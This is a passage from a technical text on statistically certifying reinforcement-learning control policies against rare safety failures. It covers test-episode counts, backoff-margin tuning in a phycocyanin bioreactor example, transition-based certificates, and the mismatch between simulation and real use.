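The designer has to choose a row before the test starts. If the designer reruns the first test after every failed attempt, a policy exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time and a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. A designer who expects to need up to five attempts can keep the total chance of error to at most 5% by allowing each attempt a 1% chance. Passing an attempt then requires 46,050 new episodes without a failure.

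Importance sampling can shorten the test in simulation, but only if the altered simulation includes every important way to fail.

### Choosing among many candidates

The safest procedure is to choose a policy on one set of episodes and test only that policy on another. Alternatively, the designer can test all candidates on a single set and keep the best one that passes. By the union bound, the chance that at least one bad candidate passes is at most the sum of their individual chances. With 100 candidates and a total error of 5%, each candidate's test is allowed an error of 0.05%, which raises the required number of episodes without a failure from 29,956 to 76,006. The bound holds even if all candidates face the same simulated disturbances, because it does not require independent results.

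The number of test episodes needed grows slowly, by about 23,000 for every tenfold increase in the number of candidate policies. But the designer has to list the candidates before seeing the test set. If an algorithm trains on the test episodes, every setting of the network's parameters is a possible candidate, so counting candidates no longer gives a useful test size.

### Safety margins tuned by simulation

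A policy that fails its test has to become safer. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, adjust safety margins and retrain until simulations indicate that the policy meets the limit. They write each safety requirement as $g_{j,t}(s_t)\le0$, where $j$ numbers the requirements and $t$ the steps. A margin $b_{j,t}\ge0$, which they call a backoff, tightens this to

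$$g_{j,t}(s_t)+b_{j,t}\le0 .$$

For the robot, $g$ could be the required distance from the stairwell minus the actual distance. The algorithm sets the backoffs as follows:

1. Train a policy without backoffs.
2. Simulate it many times. For each requirement and step, set the initial backoff to the difference between a high quantile of $g$ and its mean.
3. Multiply the initial backoffs by an adjustable factor for each requirement, and retrain from the previous policy.
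4. Simulate the new policy and calculate a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on its probability of staying safe. If the bound is too far from the target, change the factors and return to step 3.

Suppose the robot passes the stairwell at 60 centimetres on average, but at 45 or less in one crossing out of 100. With the 99% quantile, the initial backoff is 15 centimetres, and multiplying it by 1.2 would raise it to 18. Training penalizes entering the margin, so near misses affect the gradient even when the batch contains no failures.

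Retraining takes a lot of computation, so Petsagkourakis and colleagues choose the factors by Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next trial. Their examples took at most 13 iterations. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues had earlier used a single factor, which they found by bisection, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020).

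Both papers simulate a tank in which cyanobacteria produce phycocyanin, a natural food colouring. The policy controls the light and the nitrate inflow. The nitrate concentration and the ratio of product to biomass must both stay below their limits throughout the batch. *Constrained Q-Learning for Batch Process Optimization*, by Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, applies backoffs to the same process with Q-learning. Its algorithm also learns to predict the worst future violation after each action.

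| Version | Required safety | Safe runs, no backoffs | Safe runs, backoffs | Final product, no backoffs | Final product, backoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 99% | not reported | not reported | 0.172 | 0.159 |
| Bayesian optimization, known equations | 99% | 51% | 100% | 0.167 | 0.163 |
| Bayesian optimization, learned model | 95% | 24% | 97% | 0.171 | 0.153 |
| Q-learning | 99% for each requirement | 18% | 99% | 0.169 | 0.166 |

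The backoffs reduced the final product by 2% to 11%. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because the policies without backoffs made their extra product by breaking the limits.

Petsagkourakis and colleagues claim a specific level of confidence. With 1,000 simulations, a limit of 1% and 99% confidence, a policy passes if at most two simulations fail. For a policy fixed before the simulations, passing justifies 99% confidence that its failure probability is at most 1%. But the search uses each iteration's results to choose the next and stops when the bound is close to the target. The paper describes no correction for this. If each of 13 policies has a 1% chance of passing wrongly, the chance that at least one does can reach 13%. Testing the final policy on new simulations would restore the 99% confidence.

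The printed stopping rule is also too loose. It accepts a squared difference of 0.0001 between the lower bound and the target, so with a target of 99% the search can stop at a lower bound of 98%. The confidence statement requires a lower bound of at least 99%, so the designer should check the bound separately.

Pan and colleagues tune the backoffs for the two requirements separately. If a policy violates each requirement in 1% of episodes, it can violate at least one in as many as 2%. Their final policy failed in about 1% of 400 simulations. Four failures in 400 runs give 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 2.3%.

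None of these experiments has a limit below 1%. Checking with 99% confidence that a policy meets a limit of 0.01% would take at least 46,050 simulations per iteration, or about 600,000 over 13 iterations, in addition to those used for training.

### Certifying every policy from one dataset

Episodes run with one policy provide little information about another policy that makes different choices. Lu and Yi therefore collect data on individual transitions, whose probabilities are the same under every policy. Their method needs a simulator that the designer can set to any state and action. The method draws $n$ next states for each state–action pair and records how often each one occurs. These frequencies, $\hat P_{s,a}$, estimate the true transition probabilities.

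The estimates could be too optimistic, so for each pair Lu and Yi consider every distribution that is reasonably consistent with the data:

$$\mathcal C_{s,a}=\{p:\ \mathrm{KL}(\hat P_{s,a}\,\|\,p)\le\kappa_n\},\qquad \kappa_n=\frac{(d_0-1)\ln(n+1)+\ln(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|/\zeta)}{n}.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a distribution $p$ fits the observed frequencies. $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $d_0$ is the largest number of next states that any state–action pair can have. The set $\mathcal C_{s,a}$ includes distributions that give positive probability to next states that never occurred in the sample, because a rare fall may not have happened yet.

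The Bellman distributional certificate is a table of upper bounds on the failure probability for each state, remaining cost budget and time. The calculation runs backwards like the exact recursion for total costs, but uses the worst distribution in the set at every step:

$$\bar q_t(s,b)=\max_{p\in\mathcal C_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\bar q_{t+1}\big(s',\,b-c_t(s,a)\big),\qquad a=\pi_t(s,b).$$

Suppose the robot's task has 100 state–action pairs, each with two possible next states. For every pair that the policy uses, all 10,000 samples landed on the intended tile. With $\zeta=0.05$, the worst distribution in each set still gives a 0.17% chance of a fall per move. Over 100 moves, the certified failure probability can be as high as 15.5%, even though the dataset contains no falls. Lowering that bound below 0.01% would take about 25 million samples per pair, or 2.5 billion in total. Testing one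 finished policy on 29,956 episodes takes about 3 million moves.

The extra data make the certificate valid for all policies at once. With probability at least $1-\zeta$, every true transition distribution lies in its set. When they all do, the table overstates the failure probability of every policy, including one that an algorithm chose using the data. The confidence calculation therefore has to account for every state–action pair, but not for every policy. Lu and Yi's battery problem has 880 such pairs but about $10^{123}$ ways to assign one of five actions to each state, and still more if the action can depend on the remaining budget.

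### How many samples the certificate needs

The number of samples depends on two tolerances. The first, $\varepsilon$, is how much reward the learner may lose. The second, $\rho$, is a safety margin: Lu and Yi compare the learned policy with the best one whose failure probability is at most $\delta-\rho$ under their cautious rounding of costs. They prove that, with high probability, the learner finds a policy that meets the original limit and earns at most $\varepsilon$ less than this comparison policy (plus any error of the planner) if the total number of samples is of order

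$$K\left(\frac{H^3}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{H}{\rho^2}\right),$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $K$ is the number of state–action pairs, and $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter under discounting. The first term is the cost of estimating rewards and the second is the cost of checking safety near the limit. Halving $\rho$ quadruples the second term. Doubling $H$ multiplies the reward term by eight but only doubles the safety term.

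A second theorem shows that, in the worst case, any learner that uses such a simulator needs at least this many samples, up to constants and logarithms. For the safety term, the proof uses a task in which each state has one action slightly safer than the others. That action's risk per step is lower by an amount proportional to $\rho/H$, so the learner must sample every action many times to find it.

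In these constructed tasks, even the safest policy fails about 22% of the time, so the lower bound does not show that a limit of 0.01% requires samples in proportion to $1/\rho^2$. The upper bound applies at such a limit, but the margin $\rho$ must be smaller than 0.0001, so $1/\rho^2$ exceeds 100 million, and the bound multiplies this by the number of pairs.

The upper bound rests on two further assumptions:

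- **Few next states.** Each state–action pair can lead to at most $d_0$ next states, and the designer knows this number in advance. A robot that slips only onto neighbouring tiles satisfies the assumption, but one whose position varies continuously does not.
- **A planning oracle.** This is the solver mentioned earlier, which finds a nearly optimal policy among those that the certificate accepts. Lu and Yi prove that exact planning of this kind is NP-hard even with known transitions and no randomness. They show that it includes the knapsack problem, where someone must pick the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. At each step, the policy takes or skips an item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the safety cost.

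Lu and Yi ran 150 trials at each sample size on a synthetic problem where the solver could check all 256 candidate policies. With 1,000 samples or fewer per state–action pair, the certificate accepted no policy and the algorithm returned "unresolved". With 2,000 samples, the algorithm returned a policy in 30 of the 150 trials, and with 5,000 or more it returned one in every trial. Every returned policy met the limit, and with 8 million samples per pair the average return was within 0.1% of the best possible.

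### Testing a policy learned without a model

Lu and Yi's second algorithm does not estimate transition probabilities, and it allows policies that choose actions at random. It trains by policy gradient with a tightened limit of $\delta-2\rho$ and then picks one of the policies from the training run at random. To test this candidate, it runs

$$M=\left\lceil\frac{2\ln(2m/\zeta)}{\rho^2}\right\rceil$$

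new episodes for each of the $m$ constraints. It accepts the candidate if the measured failure rate plus $\rho/2$ is at most $\delta$ for every constraint, and otherwise returns "unresolved". The chance of accepting a policy that breaks a limit is at most $\zeta$. A candidate with a failure probability of at most $\delta-\rho$ passes with probability at least $1-\zeta$.

The safety guarantee does not depend on how well training worked. The training guarantee is weaker. Under several smoothness conditions, the candidate policy is on average close to a point where small changes no longer help, but it may not be the best policy and may fail the test.

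In the synthetic problem, $\rho$ was 0.0035 and the test used 602,267 episodes. The candidate failed in 12.62% of them. Adding $\rho/2$ gave 12.79%, below the 13% limit, so the algorithm accepted the candidate. An exact binomial test with the same margin and error rates would have needed about 100,000 episodes.

The difference is much larger for a small limit. With $\delta=0.0001$ and $\rho=0.00005$, the formula gives 2.95 billion episodes. The exact test that accepts up to 22 failures needs about 314,000, roughly 9,400 times fewer, and it also has a 95% chance of passing a policy whose failure probability is half the limit. The simplest exact test, which allows no failures, needs only 29,956 episodes but rejects such a policy more often.

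The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for the average of any independent values between 0 and 1, including fair coin flips, whose variance is 0.25. A failure indicator with probability 0.0001 has a variance of about 0.0001, which is 2,500 times smaller, but this does not tighten the bound. Using the Clopper–Pearson bound for the final test would keep the safety guarantee, because the proof needs only a valid upper bound on the failure probability of a policy that training has already fixed.

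### Why scenario bounds do not suit neural networks

Scenario optimization, the method from the first chapter that enforces the constraint on every outcome drawn in advance, tries to avoid a separate test by bounding how likely its solution is to fail on a new outcome. In a convex problem with $D$ decision variables, at most $D$ of the outcomes determine the solution, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. Those others provide evidence much like new test episodes. A sharper formula than the one used there requires enough outcomes $N$ to satisfy

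$$\sum_{i=0}^{D-1}\binom{N}{i}\delta^i(1-\delta)^{N-i}\le\zeta .$$

With one variable, this condition is the same as the condition for a test in which no episode fails, so a limit of 0.01% requires 29,956 outcomes at 95% confidence. With 100 variables it requires about 1.2 million, and with 10,000 about 102 million. The number of new episodes needed to test a finished policy does not depend on how many parameters the network has.

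The formula also fails without convexity, because more than $D$ outcomes can then influence the solution. A neural policy is not convex in its parameters, and every training episode may affect the final network. Petsagkourakis and colleagues point to a scenario theory for nonconvex problems as a possible further check. In that theory, the bound on the failure probability depends on how many outcomes determined the solution, which can be counted after training. If nearly all the outcomes did, the bound is close to 100%.

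### When the test differs from use

All of these guarantees rely on test episodes having the same probability distribution as episodes in use. Suppose the robot's sideways position is normally distributed, and in simulation the edge is 3.72 standard deviations from its planned path. The robot then crosses the edge in 0.01% of simulated episodes. If the real standard deviation is 20% larger, the edge is 3.10 standard deviations away and the robot crosses it in 0.1% of real episodes, ten times the limit. Running more simulations would estimate the simulated failure rate more precisely but would not correct this error.

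If the simulated and real probabilities of every event in an episode differ by at most $\eta$, the real failure probability is at most the simulated one plus $\eta$, so a designer who knew $\eta$ could allow for the simulator's error. For a limit of 0.01%, however, $\eta$ must be below 0.01%, and establishing that would take a great deal of real data. The sets in Lu and Yi's certificate do not solve this problem, because they account for errors from drawing too few samples, not errors in the simulator.

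A learned model adds errors of its own. For the 95% target in the phycocyanin study, Petsagkourakis and colleagues treated the equations as unknown and fitted a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model, to eight simulated batches. It can represent some of the uncertainty in its predictions, but eight batches are unlikely to contain a fault that occurs once in 10,000 batches.

Pan and colleagues propose training on a process model first, because learning directly on an industrial plant would take too much data, and then continuing on the real plant. The second stage can correct for differences between the model and the plant, but it also changes the policy, so the earlier test no longer applies. Testing in real use avoids the simulator's errors but takes much longer. A robot that crosses the room 10,000 times a year would need about three years to make 29,956 crossings, and the policy,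 the floor and the wheels would all have to stay the same throughout.
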